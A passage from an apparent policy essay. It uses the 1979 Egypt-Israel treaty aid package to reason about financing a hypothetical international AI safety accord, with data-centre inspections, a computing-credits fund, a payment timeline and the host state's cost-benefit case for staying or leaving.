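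The 1979 peace treaty between Egypt and Israel shows how the timing can work. The two countries signed it on 26 March. A week later, President Jimmy Carter (1979), in *Letter to Six Congressional Committee Chairmen on the Egyptian-Israeli Peace Treaty*, asked for $4.8 billion in aid over three years and warned that delay could threaten the treaty's timely implementation. The treaty took effect in April, and both countries were bound by it for almost three months before the law authorising the special aid was in place on 20 July. But Israel was leaving the Sinai peninsula in stages, so it still held part of the territory when the money was approved.

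The $4.8 billion package also required only $1.47 billion from the budget. Congress authorised $800 million to replace Israeli air bases and $300 million in economic aid for Egypt. The other $3.7 billion was in guaranteed loans, for which Congress had to set aside only $370 million. Loan guarantees could also make an AI fund easier to approve, but recipients would have to repay the loans, and Congress acknowledged in the same law that Israel and Egypt already had an "enormous external debt burden".

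Congress also stated in the law that it was not approving any other commitment made by the executive branch. A country negotiating over AI should therefore treat a president's offer as an intention until a spending law funds it.

### A model accord and fund

Suppose a frontier state wants inspectors to visit a country that hosts two large data centres. Both countries join an accord that covers a closed list of catastrophic risks. The accord has its own budget and inspectors, and its members must perform their duties whatever happens under other instruments. A member can leave after giving a year's notice.

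The same week, both countries join a fund for computing credits. Its charter does not mention the accord, and each donor may choose which countries its money supports. The frontier state announces that it will normally support accord members, and offers the host $12 million a year for five years. It immediately pays $24 million into a trust account to cover the last two years or any year it misses. The other $36 million depends on yearly votes in its legislature.

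| When | Under the accord | Under the fund |
|---|---|---|
| Signing | Both countries sign and begin ratification | The frontier state deposits $24 million |
| Year 1 | The accord takes effect, and the host admits inspectors | The legislature approves $12 million, and the host receives it |
| Year 2 | Inspections continue | The legislature approves another $12 million, and the host receives it |
| Year 3 | Inspections continue | The legislature refuses to pay, and the trustee sends $12 million from the deposit |
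| Year 4 | Members review the accord in September | Donors review the fund in March, and the trustee sends the last $12 million |
| Year 5 | The host stays, or leaves if it gave notice in year 4 | The host receives nothing unless the legislature pays again |

The refusal in year 3 breaks neither agreement, because the yearly payments were always subject to a vote. The host cannot lawfully turn inspectors away, and it has no immediate reason to, since its credits still arrive. It can protest to the fund's board and look for another donor. The deposit gives the frontier state's government until the end of year 4 to change its legislators' minds.

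Suppose membership costs the host $8 million a year more than the safety it gains is worth. If members receive $12 million a year that the host would not get outside the accord, it is $4 million better off as a member. By the March review, payments have stopped and the host sees only a 50% chance that they will resume. It therefore expects $6 million a year, which is less than the $8 million net cost, so it does better to give notice. If the accord paid $3 million a year towards hosting inspectors, the net cost would fall to $5 million, and the host would stay despite the doubt about the fund.
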